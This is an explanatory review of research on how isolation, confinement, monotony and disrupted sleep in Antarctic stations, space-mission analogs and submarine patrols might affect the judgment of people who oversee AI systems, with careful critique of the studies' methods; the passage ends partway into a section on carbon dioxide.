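# How isolation and confinement affect the judgment of people who oversee AI

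## The question and the terms it needs

Research on isolation and confinement studies people who live or work cut off from others, in a small space, or both. Its usual subjects are winter crews in Antarctica, submariners, volunteers in sealed chambers and the crews of simulated space missions. People who oversee AI may come to work under similar conditions. An overseer is a person whose judgment is used to check, correct or direct an AI system, and the job can take very different forms.

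Suppose a reviewer works from ten at night until six in the morning in a restricted room, with her phone in a locker outside. She reads the commands an AI system has issued, the files it has opened and the notes it has written, and decides which entries warrant an alarm. Nearly all the entries are harmless. She has at most one colleague in the room, and she is not allowed to talk at home about what she reads.

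Now suppose a man moves into a sealed residence for a year, with books, a desk and no visitors, to work out what an AI should aim for. The developers have promised to act on his answer. (Some proposals for this kind of boxed deliberation would put a simulated person in his place.)

Almost nobody has studied whether isolation and confinement lead overseers of AI to worse conclusions, so the evidence comes from people doing other work. How well it applies to overseers depends on what those people experienced and what the researchers measured, and the literature is often imprecise about both.

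### Isolation, confinement and monotony

Isolation is reduced contact with people outside one's own group, or with anyone at all. Confinement means staying within a small space that one cannot freely leave. Many writers treat the words as near-synonyms. Roychowdhury (2020), in *2019 Novel Coronavirus Disease, Crisis, and Isolation*, criticized researchers for using isolation, loneliness, solitude, quarantine and confinement interchangeably, but also grouped the other four under isolation.

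Fraser's review for NASA, *The Effects of Confinement as a Factor in Manned Space Flight*, gives an older and more careful scheme. It divides confinement into physical and temporal kinds. A harness or cabin wall confines a person physically, while a rigid work schedule or a mission length set by someone else confines them temporally. Isolation can be perceptual, when the senses receive too little or only a meaningless blur, or social. Social isolation includes solitude but also rejection, so a crew member whom the others shun is isolated even when eating with them. Fraser thought that isolation and confinement rarely occur separately, though neither implies the other.

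Being confined is different from being alone. The crews of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines can be at sea for six months or more, according to The Economist's *What space, submarines and polar research teach about extreme teamwork*. These sailors are confined and cut off from home, but each has a hundred or so other people within a few minutes' walk. Someone who reviews an AI's work at night may see no one for eight hours, but then has breakfast with her family.

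*Confinement vs. Isolation as Analogue Environments for Mars Missions* (Tafforin, 2015) used two cases to distinguish isolation from confinement. The schooner *Tara* drifted for 507 days locked in the Arctic pack ice. Its crews were far from any settlement but could step off the ship, so Tafforin classed them as isolated and not confined. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in sealed modules at an institute in Moscow, and Tafforin classed them as confined and not isolated. That second classification works only if isolation means remoteness. If it means reduced contact with outsiders, the Mars-500 crew were isolated too. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review by Tonon, de Abreu and colleagues (2024), came closer to the sense used here, defining isolation as separation from regular routines and usual physical social contact, with or without confinement.

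People can also have restricted contact, in which messages may arrive late, pass through a censor or have to avoid certain subjects. The reviewer has the last kind of restriction. She can telephone anyone in the morning, but she can't discuss the one subject on which a second opinion might help her. A polar cook with a bad satellite link has less contact overall but may be freer to talk through a work problem.

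None of this determines how a person feels. *The utility of animal models*, a review of research for space exploration, points out that people can feel lonely in company. The reason for isolation also affects how people experience it. Prisons use isolation as a punishment, while monks and anchorites have sought it out. The experience of the man in the sealed residence might resemble a prisoner's or a monk's, depending on how he came to be there and whether he still wants to stay.

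Finally, monotony means long stretches of unchanging surroundings, or of tasks in which little happens. A guard watching screens in a busy building can experience a lot of it without being isolated or confined. The night reviewer probably has a more monotonous task than a polar scientist but a less monotonous life overall.

### What judgment is, and what it is not

Judgment means weighing evidence and options to reach a conclusion or decision. Attention, memory, mood and relations within a group all affect judgment but are distinct from it, and researchers have measured them far more often. Palinkas, in *Summary of Research Issues in Behavior and Performance*, proposed that studies of isolated crews should always assess at least task ability, emotional stability and social compatibility. Task ability includes judgment, but also reaction speed, memory and steering a vehicle, so even a clear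 finding about "performance" may have nothing to do with judgment.

A lapse of attention can limit the night reviewer's judgment by causing her to miss evidence. If an alert flashes for two seconds and she doesn't see it, she cannot weigh it. If the record stays on the screen until she has dealt with it, she can reread it, and slower reactions will delay her but perhaps do no other harm. A weaker memory might matter more, because a command may look suspicious only to someone who remembers a similar one from Tuesday.

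Mood is a poor guide to judgment. An unhappy reviewer can still read carefully, and may even be less inclined to approve things without checking them properly. A cheerful, close-knit team can agree on a mistaken reading because nobody wants to cause friction. Bad relations could harm judgment if people stop sharing doubts, or have no effect if each person works alone. All of these links are plausible, but each needs its own evidence, so a study that finds worse mood after six months has not shown that judgment also got worse.

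### How researchers measure the effects

The most common test of sustained attention is the psychomotor vigilance test. In the version used in *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance*, a study of manual spacecraft docking, the participant watches a screen for ten minutes. A millisecond counter appears at random intervals of two to ten seconds, and the participant presses a button as fast as possible to stop it, which shows the reaction time. A response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse, and one faster than 130 milliseconds is excluded as a guess, because nobody reacts that fast.

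The way the test is scored can change what it measures. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* separates out lapses longer than three seconds, because the eyes are then very probably closed. Counting those lapses measures how often a person falls asleep, while the average speed of prompt responses measures how quickly an awake person reacts. As the paper's title indicates, lost sleep can impair performance on one task without impairing it on another. The test is short and detects sleepiness well, but it does not require any weighing of evidence.

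Mood questionnaires list words such as "tense", "lively" or "worn out", and respondents rate how far each has applied to them over the past week, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Researchers add the ratings into scores for moods such as anxiety, fatigue and anger. The scores depend on respondents' candour and patience. In *Beyond the lab coat*, a review of methods in space research, Van Puyvelde, van den Berg and colleagues (2025) warned of survey fatigue, which grows as workload and sleep loss increase. The answers may therefore become least reliable in the weeks that interest researchers most.

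Conflict reports work in much the same way. Crew members note how many disputes they had, with whom and how serious they were, or rate how well the group holds together. Some teams now add sensors. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* describes a ten-month Antarctic winter in which wearable devices recorded who was near whom, while repeated assessments covered cohesion, conflict, loneliness and mistrust. A proximity sensor can show that two people spent an hour together, but not whether they were arguing or playing chess.

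Gambling tasks come closest to measuring decisions. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks, and each card brings a win and sometimes a penalty. In the standard version, two decks pay 100 play dollars a card but carry penalties of 1,250 over every ten cards, for a net loss of 250. The other two pay 50 a card, with penalties of 250 over every ten, for a net gain of 250. Players do not know this at the start, and the score reflects how far they move towards the better decks. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each button press inflates an on-screen balloon and adds a little money, until the player banks the money or loses it when the balloon bursts. The number of presses indicates appetite for risk.

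These tasks have right answers, or at least known odds, and quick feedback. The reviewer may never learn whether the entry she passed at four in the morning was harmless, and the man deciding what an AI should aim for has no score to check his decision against. A shift in risk-taking is also hard to judge as good or bad. A more cautious reviewer raises more false alarms but misses fewer real problems, and whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

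Researchers have also tended to use such measures separately. Johnson, Pepping and colleagues noted that nobody had studied cognitive performance, emotional responses and reaction time in action-related tasks together during long stays in isolated and confined settings. Without taking these measurements from the same people over the same months, researchers can't easily tell whether the people whose mood fell also made different decisions.

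### The settings

Much of the research takes place in analogs, settings on Earth that reproduce some of the conditions of spaceflight. *Increasing fidelity in lunar and martian analogs for behavioral health and performance* (2025), a review by staff of NASA and one of its contractors, distinguishes extreme settings, such as Antarctic stations, from controlled ones, such as sealed habitats. The danger and remoteness of a polar station are real, but researchers must fit their studies around the crew's work. In a sealed habitat, researchers can set the temperature, schedule and food, and repeat the same mission with new people, but the participants know that they are still on Earth and that help is nearby.

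The table compares these settings with the two AI cases. The figures for Antarctica and the laboratories are based on the studies that Tonon and colleagues reviewed. The Mars-500 figures come from Tafforin, and the figures for the other habitats come from the 2025 NASA review. A winter-over is a stay at a polar station through the months when nobody can normally arrive or leave.

| Setting | Group size | Duration | Outside contact | Freedom to leave |
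|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter-over | About a dozen, or many more | 10 to 12 months | Telephone, email and video, with interruptions | None until winter ends |
| Submarine patrol | Often a hundred or more | Weeks to six months or longer | Very restricted | None in normal circumstances |
| HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston | 4 | About 45 days in recent missions | Restricted, sometimes with an artificial delay | Physically possible |
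| Moscow habitat (Mars-500, SIRIUS) | 6 | 520 days; 8 months | Restricted | Physically possible |
| Isolation laboratory | One person or a small group | 8 hours to 21 days | Usually little or none | May stop early |
| Night reviewer of an AI system | One or a few | One shift, repeated for months | Restricted in the room; no talk of the work outside it | Goes home daily; can resign |
| Person secluded to decide an AI's aims | One, possibly simulated | Months or years | None, or only what the designers allow | Depends on the design |

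The last column, whether people can leave, is important despite its thin coverage. Someone who could leave but chooses to stay is in a different position from someone who can't leave, even if their rooms are identical. The review by Tonon and colleagues includes five simulated space missions, none with a report of whether participants could end their isolation early.

### Limits common to the research

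Studies of cognition in spaceflight have few participants. Strangman, Sipes and Beven (2014), in *Human Cognitive Performance in Spaceflight and Analogue Environments*, found 11 studies of flights longer than 21 days, covering 42 people. Another 21 studies covered 70 people on shorter flights, and 55 dealt with analog environments on Earth. The procedures varied too much to pool the results formally. In a crew of six, one person whose score drops by 30 points lowers the average by five, which can look like a decline across the crew even if nobody else changed. A real decline can also go undetected in so small a group, so "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed. More data is slow to collect. Van Puyvelde and colleagues needed 14 years and seven Antarctic campaigns to obtain laboratory-grade sleep recordings from 30 women.

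Participants are also unusual. They volunteer, and many pass medical and psychological screening, so Tonon and colleagues expected Antarctic studies to understate how strongly most people would react to unexpected isolation. McMurdo, the American station, no longer screens its crews psychologically, though, according to the 2025 NASA review, and Palinkas reported that Japan's Antarctic programme accepted candidates with a history of mental disorder when the American one did not. All the participants in the laboratory experiments that Tonon and colleagues reviewed were men, and most were young. AI overseers would also be selected, but probably for technical skill and trustworthiness with secrets, which need not favour people who cope well alone.

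Few studies have a control group, meaning similar people who take the same tests at the same times without going into isolation. *Chronic, acute and protocol-dependent effects of exercise on psycho-physiological health* describes a 120-day mission with six participants, no control group and many experiments running at once. *Shifts in broadband power and alpha peak frequency observed during long-term isolation* also lacks a control group, but cites earlier work by the same team in which a non-isolated group did not change over time. That comparison helps a little, though it involves different people tested at a different time.

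The gap is most serious when people take the same test repeatedly, because they get better at it. If practice adds eight points to a crew's score over a winter and isolation removes five, the crew comes home scoring three points higher, and isolation appears to have helped. Comparison with a control group that gained the full eight points would reveal the loss. Another remedy is to train people before departure until their scores level off. One team gave 30 practice sessions over eight months before a six-day spaceflight. But Van Puyvelde and colleagues caution that moderate strain may no longer show in a skill practiced that much. They add that ordinary tests can be too easy to reveal small declines in highly trained people, and that worry before departure can lower the starting score, which makes later scores look like improvement.

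The stressors also arrive together. An Antarctic winter combines isolation with cold, months of darkness and disturbed sleep, and the high inland stations also have thin air. Fraser had already observed that hardly any of the available experiments set out to study confinement itself, which was merely one of the conditions present. This is perhaps the most awkward limit for AI oversight. The night reviewer shares the monotony and poor sleep of a polar crew, but she breathes ordinary air and sees daylight on her days off. A decline caused by altitude would therefore not apply to her, and one caused by lost sleep would apply equally if she worked in a crowded office.

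## Winter crews at Antarctic stations

Much of the recent research on polar isolation comes from Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau. It stands at about 3,200 metres, and the nearest other station is 560 kilometres away. Twelve to fifteen people usually spend the winter there, including scientists, technicians, a cook and a doctor. Nobody can reach them between mid-February and mid-November. The sun stays below the horizon for about three months, and the temperature outside can drop to minus 80 degrees Celsius, so the crew spend nearly all their time indoors together.

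### Suspicion and conflict at Concordia

In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (2026), Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues followed 12 members of one Concordia crew for ten months. Participants filled in questionnaires in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, each time after two weeks of wearing a chest sensor during the day. These sensors recorded when two people faced each other within about a metre and a half, and wall sensors recorded which rooms participants used. Two people left for medical reasons after the first round, and two replacements joined the study.

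Most measures worsened over the winter. Loneliness and conflict rose, cohesion fell, and people rated their own performance lower. All four changes appeared in two statistical analyses, although one could use only the nine or ten people who had answered every time. The performance rating came from three questions, including whether the person had met their assigned goals. A lonely or discouraged person might rate the same work lower, so the decline could reflect lower confidence as much as worse work. The study did not test judgment.

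The paper also emphasizes a rise in suspicion, for which the evidence is weaker. Participants completed a questionnaire with two halves, one on "ideas of reference" (the belief that others are watching or talking about oneself) and one on persecutory ideas (the belief that others intend harm). Scores on each half run from 16 (no such thoughts) to 80. An analysis of variance, which checks whether the four averages differ in any pattern, showed no overall effect of time on either half. A growth model, which fits a trend and can include people who missed a questionnaire, showed scores on both halves rising. For ideas of reference, the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.07 to 3.11, so it only just excluded zero.

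The researchers also compared months 3 and 6. The average for ideas of reference rose from 18.5 to 22.4 (reported as t(11) = -2.11, P = 0.03). That P value appears to be one-sided, meaning it counts the chance of a rise this large but not of an equally large fall. The usual two-sided value is about 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers commit to a direction in advance, but here they chose which months to compare after looking at the graphs.

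The rise was also small and uneven. A person adds four points by moving up one step on four of the sixteen questions. The spread of scores more than doubled between months 3 and 6, which suggests that a few people changed a lot and most hardly changed. One participant scored above 40 on both halves, a level that Cantisani and colleagues class as severe. If that person started near the average and reached 41 by month 6, he or she accounted for almost half of the crew's increase. The researchers report that the increase remained significant without this participant, which is quite possible because removing an extreme score reduces the spread as well as the average. Suspicion probably rose somewhat in this crew, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that cohesion fell.

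The questions were about crewmates, such as whether the person had spent time thinking about others gossiping. Nobody measured whether the crew grew more suspicious of instruments, reports or anything else they had to assess at work. An overseer who came to distrust her colleagues might dismiss a second opinion she ought to take seriously. But that is an inference, and it gives no reason to think she would examine an AI's work more sceptically.

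Less expectedly, people tended to report more suspicion and conflict, less cohesion and poorer performance at times when the sensors recorded more close contact than was usual for them. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that prolonged close confinement may strain a crew more than isolation itself does. They also caution that the contact may not have been friendly, and that lonely people may seek out company without getting what they need from it.

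The paper's results show daily contact falling between months 1 and 9, but its discussion refers to contact increasing. If contact fell as suspicion and conflict rose, one would expect each person to be less suspicious when they had more contact, but the paper reports the opposite. Missing data may explain part of this. About 40% of the daily records from worn sensors showed no contact, compared with about 10% for the wall sensors. The station's doctor observed that some people took their sensors off deliberately, sometimes while withdrawing from the group.

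French and Italian crew members also spent more time with their compatriots than with each other, especially by month 9. Shared language is an obvious reason, and shared jobs may be another, because the sensors did not separate work from leisure. The study did not record what people talked about, so it cannot show whether the two groups stopped sharing doubts about their work. It also covers only one crew, and earlier research on three crews at the South Pole found that their social networks developed quite differently from one year to the next.

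### Time alone, and conflict at other stations

*Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two earlier Concordia winters, 2015 and 2016. The crews wore watches that detected one another by Bluetooth, and 21 of the 25 people wore them enough for the analysis. In both winters the crew spent more time alone as the mission went on, but individuals differed a great deal. In 2015, two people were alone for more than three quarters of the time measured, while another spent about as much time with others as the average for three months and then withdrew.

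This fits the fall in contact that Cantisani and colleagues report. However, the watches were less precise than the chest sensors. Their indoor range was 10 to 20 metres, so they could record two people in neighbouring rooms as being together.

Basner and colleagues use proximity as a measure of cohesion, which is doubtful. In the later crew, people reported less cohesion when they had more contact. Basner's team also asked the research doctor each year to rate how good each crew member was to live with. Higher ratings went with more time together in one winter and less in the other. Spending time alone may be a sign of trouble or a way to avoid it, and the team suggests that it could be a way of coping. The method did show when a particular person started to keep away from the rest, which a questionnaire might miss.

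Conflict rose at three Australian stations on the Antarctic coast, as it did at Concordia. Sletten, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, studied 51 people at Davis, Mawson and Casey. In April, 30% of those who answered reported at least moderate personal conflict in the group, and in September 73% did. Reports of conflict over ways of working rose from 11% to 54%. The share who thought the team was at least moderately cohesive fell from 96% to 58%. Only 27 people answered in April and 37 in September, so some of the change may reflect who replied, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

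### Mood, "hibernation" and the third quarter

Researchers use the name winter-over syndrome for a group of complaints that tend to appear in the dark months, including low mood, poor sleep, headaches and loss of motivation. Some descriptions also include a temporary decline in thinking. Not every crew develops it, and the mood changes are often milder than the name suggests.

*Mental Health, Physical Symptoms and Biomarkers of Stress* (Alfano, Bower and colleagues) followed 110 people at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole, for up to nine months. Over time, participants felt less inspired, determined and in control, and reported more restlessness, inattention and sleepiness. Their scores for worry and related feelings did not change significantly. Sixteen people withdrew before they were due to leave Antarctica, seven of them because they were evacuated for medical or behavioural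 emergencies, so the later averages probably leave out some of those who fared worst.

*Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) reports a similar loss of positive feeling without much gain in negative feeling. Each month, the researchers asked 27 people from two Concordia crews whether they dealt with problems by tackling them directly, distracting themselves, avoiding the problems, or telling themselves that worse things happen. Use of all four strategies fell to a low around midwinter, as did positive feelings, while negative feelings stayed low throughout. The researchers had expected avoidance to increase in midwinter as active problem-solving declined.

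The researchers suggested that the crews had entered "psychological hibernation", a state in which people save effort by reacting less to a situation they can neither change nor leave. They compared it to the "Antarctic stare", an older term for drifting off and becoming less aware of one's surroundings. In their view, hibernation may help people get through the winter.

Other explanations are possible. People may have fewer problems in a quiet winter. They may also tire of a 47-item coping questionnaire and start ticking "seldom". A full recovery in the final months would count against that, but the recovery was clearest for comforting thoughts and positive mood, and barely visible for active problem-solving. Sandal and colleagues add that participants may have been reluctant to admit distress.

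If hibernation is real, it could affect an overseer's work even if it did her no harm. She might notice an odd entry in an AI's records and not bother to pursue it. Sandal and colleagues asked whether people in this state respond less well to emergencies, but they did not test it.

Researchers have long debated the timing of the midwinter low. In 1991 Bechtel and Berning proposed the third-quarter phenomenon, the idea that people cope worst just after the midpoint of a mission, whatever its length. The proposed reason is that they realize then that the mission is only half over.

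Winter crews in Antarctica arrive and leave at about the same time every year, which makes it hard to tell whether a slump in July comes from the darkness or from the thought of the months remaining. For a crew that stays from early February to mid-November, the halfway point falls in late June, within days of the winter solstice. Separating the two causes would require missions that differ in length or starting season.

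The idea has nevertheless failed the broadest test so far. Hawkes and Norris (2017), in *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel*, combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants and found that negative mood did not peak in August and September, which they treated as the third quarter. Sletten and colleagues did not see the pattern at the Australian stations either. Conflict and cohesion there were at their worst in September, the last month of measurement, which looks more like a steady decline than a slump followed by recovery. The low in coping at Concordia came at the predicted time, but midwinter could also explain it, and the predicted negative mood did not appear. Some crews may well have a bad July, but this evidence does little to justify a rule that overseers on a long assignment need extra checks just after the halfway mark.

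Hawkes and Norris also found that negative mood was greater at the start of a deployment than at the end. This is less surprising given the positive effects that Palinkas and Suedfeld describe in their reviews of polar psychology. Many people cope well with a winter and come away with a sense of personal growth, and some report better health. Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues (2016), in *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions*, draw on the same work and mention greater confidence in one's own abilities, as well as pleasure in the landscape, a comfortable base and good company. Someone may quarrel with crewmates during the winter and still remember the year as one of the best of their life. The effect of these benefits on judgment is less clear, because a more confident person may persist with a difficult question or may be slower to admit a mistake.

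### Attention, memory and the brain

Test results are mixed on whether crews' thinking worsens along with their mood and their relations with one another. Barkaszi and colleagues summarize three earlier Antarctic studies: one found a decline in performance, one found no change and one found an improvement.

A study of the 2011 Concordia crew tested 13 men about every six weeks. In one task, the men pressed a button to show whether a tone was short or long, while ignoring occasional changes in pitch. In the other task, they reported the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows, some of which pointed the opposite way. Responses became faster in both tasks over the winter. The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain, and the later signals associated with attention did not change significantly.

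The results do not support Barkaszi and colleagues' conclusion that the conditions did no harm to cognition. The study had no control group and the crew took no tests before the expedition, so improvement through practice may have hidden a decline. The men were also already living at altitude when they were first tested, so any immediate harm from the thin air would have lowered their baseline scores.

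*Exercise in Isolation* (Abeln and colleagues, 2015) reports how the same crew did on other mental tasks. Scores rose by about a third between the first and seventh sessions, both among men who exercised a lot and among those who exercised little, but the rise was not statistically significant. Abeln and colleagues attributed it to learning and acknowledged that their tests might have missed a real decline. Both papers concern the same men in the same winter, so together they provide evidence from only one crew.

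In *Cognitive performance during prolonged periods in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Connaboy, Sinnott and colleagues found a similar result over five months at an inland and a coastal station. Scores improved on a set of cognitive tests and on a task linking perception to action, while sustained attention changed little. These findings make a large, general loss of mental ability during an Antarctic winter unlikely. They provide much less evidence about a small loss, or about judgment, which researchers at Concordia have studied with gambling tasks.

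Sletten and colleagues instead compared each person's test results at different hours and used urine samples to estimate the timing of the body clock. People did worse on two memory tests the longer they had been awake, and when they took them during their biological night, the period when the body is set for sleep. Of the 50 people with usable sleep records, 34 slept at least sometimes at the wrong point in this cycle. When they did, they averaged 6.1 hours of sleep instead of 7.3.

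This finding applies to AI oversight more readily than most Antarctic findings, because the night reviewer is likely to be awake during much of her biological night. But the evidence comes from memory tests and does not show how often a tired person would misjudge a suspicious command.

The best-known claim about isolation and the brain comes from a study of nine people by Alexander Stahn, of the Charité hospital in Berlin, and his colleagues. The five men and four women spent 14 months at Neumayer III, a German station on an Antarctic ice shelf. They were cut off from the outside world for nine of those months, according to the Alfred Wegener Institute's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain*. Researchers tested the crew's concentration, memory, reaction time and spatial thinking before, during and after the stay. Nine people who did not go to Antarctica took the same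 tests, according to the Max Planck Society's text of the same title.

Eight of the nine crew members had brain scans. The medical news site the limbic reported that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in memory and spatial thinking, shrank more in the crew than in the control group. The loss in the crew was about 7.2%, plus or minus 3. Some areas of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and decisions, also lost volume. Blood levels of BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells grow, had fallen by the end of the first quarter and had not recovered six weeks after the expedition. People whose BDNF fell more tended to lose more volume in the dentate gyrus and to do worse on tests of spatial processing and selective attention.

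The control group makes this study stronger than most in Antarctica, but a correlation among eight or nine people can depend on one or two of them. Stahn urged caution because of the small sample. According to the news report, the team also could not easily tell which parts of the expedition had deprived people of company or stimulation.

Scans of 25 people from two Concordia crews also showed losses in brain volume. Mathias Basner and David Roalf of the University of Pennsylvania led the study, which Horvath (2025) described for the university in *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*. Several brain areas were smaller immediately after the winter than before it, but most of the changes had reversed about six months after the crew came home. A 2026 review, *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, describes only a partial recovery after five months. People who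 slept better lost less volume. Better sleep may have protected them, or the people who were coping best may also have slept better.

The scans are a reason to test the judgment of returning crews, but they can't replace such a test, because a smaller brain region does not by itself show that a person reasons less well.

### Altitude, darkness and cold

At Concordia, thin air could explain effects that might otherwise be attributed to isolation. The crew gets about as much oxygen as they would at 3,800 metres near the equator, and many members of the 2011 crew had badly disturbed breathing at night. In 24 interviews with people who had lived in polar and simulated space settings, *Living on the edge* (2022) found the most severe sleep complaints at Concordia. Altitude may also affect the brain scans. *Chronic hypoxia reshapes the brain* (2026) reports smaller volumes in parts of the hippocampus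 and amygdala among people who had moved to high altitude long before and had not been isolated in Antarctica.

Thin air cannot explain the shrinkage that Stahn's team reported at Neumayer, which lies close to sea level, or the growth of conflict at the Australian stations, which are also low-lying. It may still add to the strain at Concordia. Descriptive figures in *The data on psychological adaptation during polar winter-overs* (2020) put average cohesion at between 3.2 and 3.6 on three Concordia missions and at 3.9 and 4.0 on two missions at Terre Adélie, on the coast. But the crews and buildings also differed, so altitude may not explain the gap.

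Darkness is harder to rule out because it disrupts the body clock, which in turn disrupts sleep, mood and performance. Of the three Australian stations, Davis has 38 days without a sunrise, Mawson has 16 and Casey has none. Sletten and colleagues thought that mood followed time on the expedition more closely than day length. They also found that people who had been at the station over the summer had worse mood than those who arrived for the winter. That suggests darkness is not the whole explanation, but the summer group had also spent longer in the cold and longer with some of the same colleagues.

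Cold limits time outdoors, and long exposure to it changes the activity of the thyroid, a gland whose hormones affect energy and mood. Sandal and colleagues list these changes among the proposed causes of winter-over syndrome, along with the loss of daylight and the psychological effect of time passing.

To find out how much isolation contributes, researchers would need to compare winter crews with people who live through similar cold and darkness but can travel and choose their company. Residents of Arctic towns might be suitable if they took the same tests at the same points in winter.

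## Submarine patrols

The work of a nuclear-armed submarine's crew resembles AI oversight more closely than a polar scientist's does. Submariners are trained specialists who keep watch over dangerous technology, and they are not allowed to discuss much of the job with outsiders. On a French patrol of about 70 days, they have no telephone, internet or other contact with family and friends. They do not face the cold and thin air that complicate research at Concordia, but they see no daylight and breathe recycled air. Unlike the night reviewer, they live where they work.

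### Sleep and mood on French patrols

In *Sleeping under the Ocean* (2015), Trousselard, Leger and colleagues studied 19 men aboard the missile submarine *Le Téméraire*. They recorded each man's sleep on day 21 of a 70-day patrol and again on day 51. The men slept an average of 6 hours 46 minutes the first time and 6 hours 33 minutes the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol and the men's own ratings of their sleep did not change significantly either.

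The researchers had expected worse, and they credit the ship's routine. The lighting imitated a 24-hour day, meals came at fixed times, and no stretch of operational work lasted more than four hours. They also suggest that isolation may have helped, because nobody lost sleep to a commute or family duties. The night reviewer could be worse off than a submariner in this respect, since she has to sleep through the morning while her household is awake.

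The only mood score to worsen significantly was "confusion", which rose from 0.9 to 2.3. This score measures how muddled a man feels rather than how well he thinks. The researchers made 22 comparisons between the two dates, so one or two would probably look significant even if nothing had changed. But all six mood scores worsened, and average sleepiness rose from 8.9 to 10.6 on a scale where 10 counts as sleepy. Sleep probably did not change much between the third week and the eighth, and mood may have slipped a little.

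The study can't show what happened before the third week. Trousselard and colleagues took no measurements ashore, because they thought heavy work and the coming separation would disturb the men's last nights at home. They also took their measurements on the night in the three-day work cycle that gave the men the best chance of sleeping well. The participants were the first to volunteer and had served on missile submarines for more than four years on average, so people who sleep badly at sea may already have left.

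*Is Regular Physical Activity Practice During a Submarine Patrol an Efficient Coping Strategy?* (Martin-Krumm, Lefranc and colleagues, 2021) did include measurements from before departure. Twenty-nine men from another French submarine, *Le Triomphant*, answered questionnaires before the patrol, around days 10 and 50, and a month after returning. Their positive feelings fell from about 4.0 on a five-point scale to 3.3 and then 3.1, and had recovered by the last questionnaire. Their negative feelings were strongest before they left and fell once they were at sea.

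This looks like the pattern that Sandal and colleagues called psychological hibernation at Concordia, where positive feelings faded without much increase in distress. However, worry about leaving home may have raised the negative scores at the start, which would explain part of the pattern. The results cannot test the third-quarter phenomenon because the patrol was due to last between 60 and 80 days, so day 50 could have fallen in the third or the last quarter.

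The researchers also compared the sixteen men who exercised for at least 620 minutes over the patrol with the twelve who exercised less. In the published scores, average energy fell from 10.2 to 6.9 in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in how their energy changed. These scores don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the active men kept a stable level of energy while the others did not. The two groups have exactly the same average and spread at the second measurement at sea, which may be a copying error.

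A month after the patrol, the active men reported worse general health than before it, while the less active men did not. The active men's sleep also tended to be worse. Exercise may not have caused this, because the men chose how much to do. Martin-Krumm and colleagues suggest that some used it to manage stress.

The tests of the senses covered only balance and vision. During the patrol, the less active men could not stand on one leg for as long as before, while the active men showed no significant change. In the vision test, the two groups held a page at different distances to read it, but they already differed before departure. Martin-Krumm and colleagues write that submariners' thinking deteriorates during a patrol, citing an earlier French medical thesis, but they did not test this themselves.

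### Watches that do not fit the day

Submarines need people on duty at all hours, and for decades most enlisted men on American boats worked an 18-hour cycle of six hours on watch and twelve off. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2020) review what this does to the body clock in *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments*. The clock's natural cycle is slightly longer than 24 hours. Light corrects it each day, with some help from mealtimes and other routines. People can adjust to an artificial day of about 22 to 28 hours, but 18 hours is too short.

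Suppose a sailor finishes a watch at 6 a.m. on Monday and goes to sleep at 8 a.m. His watches start 18 hours apart, and his sleep shifts with them, so his next three sleeps begin at 2 a.m. on Tuesday, 8 p.m. on Tuesday and 2 p.m. on Wednesday. By Thursday he is back to 8 a.m. He has gone to bed four times in three days, but his body clock has prepared him for sleep only three times, at roughly the same hour each night, so at least two of the four sleeps fall mostly in his biological day.

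The body clock also drifts. Kelly and colleagues, whose work Guo's team summarizes, measured melatonin, a hormone the body releases at night, in 20 men on an American missile submarine. The men's melatonin cycle lasted 24.35 hours on average, as one would expect if nothing was correcting their body clocks, so it ran about 21 minutes later each day. At that rate, a man's biological night would fall around midday by the ship's clock after five weeks and return to its original time after ten.

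Guo and colleagues connect the 18-hour schedule with short and broken sleep, though actual sleep varied widely, from under six hours a day to nine. In a survey of 122 submariners, more than three quarters had medical complaints, most often difficulty sleeping. Alertness is normally lowest late at night and in the early morning, but a drifting body clock can move that low point into any watch. Naitoh and colleagues found that the usual daily rise and fall in how active and happy men felt disappeared during a ten-week patrol. Guo and colleagues also cite a Canadian evaluation of watch schedules that put submariners' mental effectiveness at a dangerously low level, but they give no figures.

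The US Navy ordered all its submarines to adopt a 24-hour schedule by the end of 2014. Before that, the crew of the USS *Maryland* had tried one and reported favourably on their fatigue, energy and morale. Their reports are encouraging but don't show that they made fewer mistakes, and crews may welcome a new schedule for many reasons.

A schedule built around whole days does not guarantee better sleep. Trousselard and colleagues describe an American trial in which 40 submariners followed a pattern that repeated every 72 hours. It included the same 24 hours of watch as four 18-hour cycles, but grouped them to allow longer breaks. The men slept less on it than on the 18-hour cycle. *The Sleep Regularity Index*, a study of shift schedules that draws on US Navy practice, offers a likely reason: how well people sleep in their time off depends on the time of day. Another traditional pattern, four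 hours on and eight off, puts a sailor on watch at the same two times every day. His body clock is less likely to drift, but he may have to split his sleep into two periods.

The night reviewer starts work at ten every evening and sees daylight, so her body clock will probably stay close to 24 hours. But it may never adjust to night work, in which case she will assess the AI's commands at four in the morning, when she is least alert. Rotating the staff would spread the night shifts among more people, but Guo and colleagues warn that frequent shift changes have an effect similar to jet lag.

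### Carbon dioxide in closed rooms

People breathe out carbon dioxide, so it builds up in any poorly ventilated room. Outdoor air contains about 400 parts per million (ppm). American submarines routinely operate at 2,000 to 5,000 ppm, and an office meeting room can reach 1,900 ppm. If such levels impaired decisions, the effect would matter for AI overseers in sealed secure rooms as well as for submariners.

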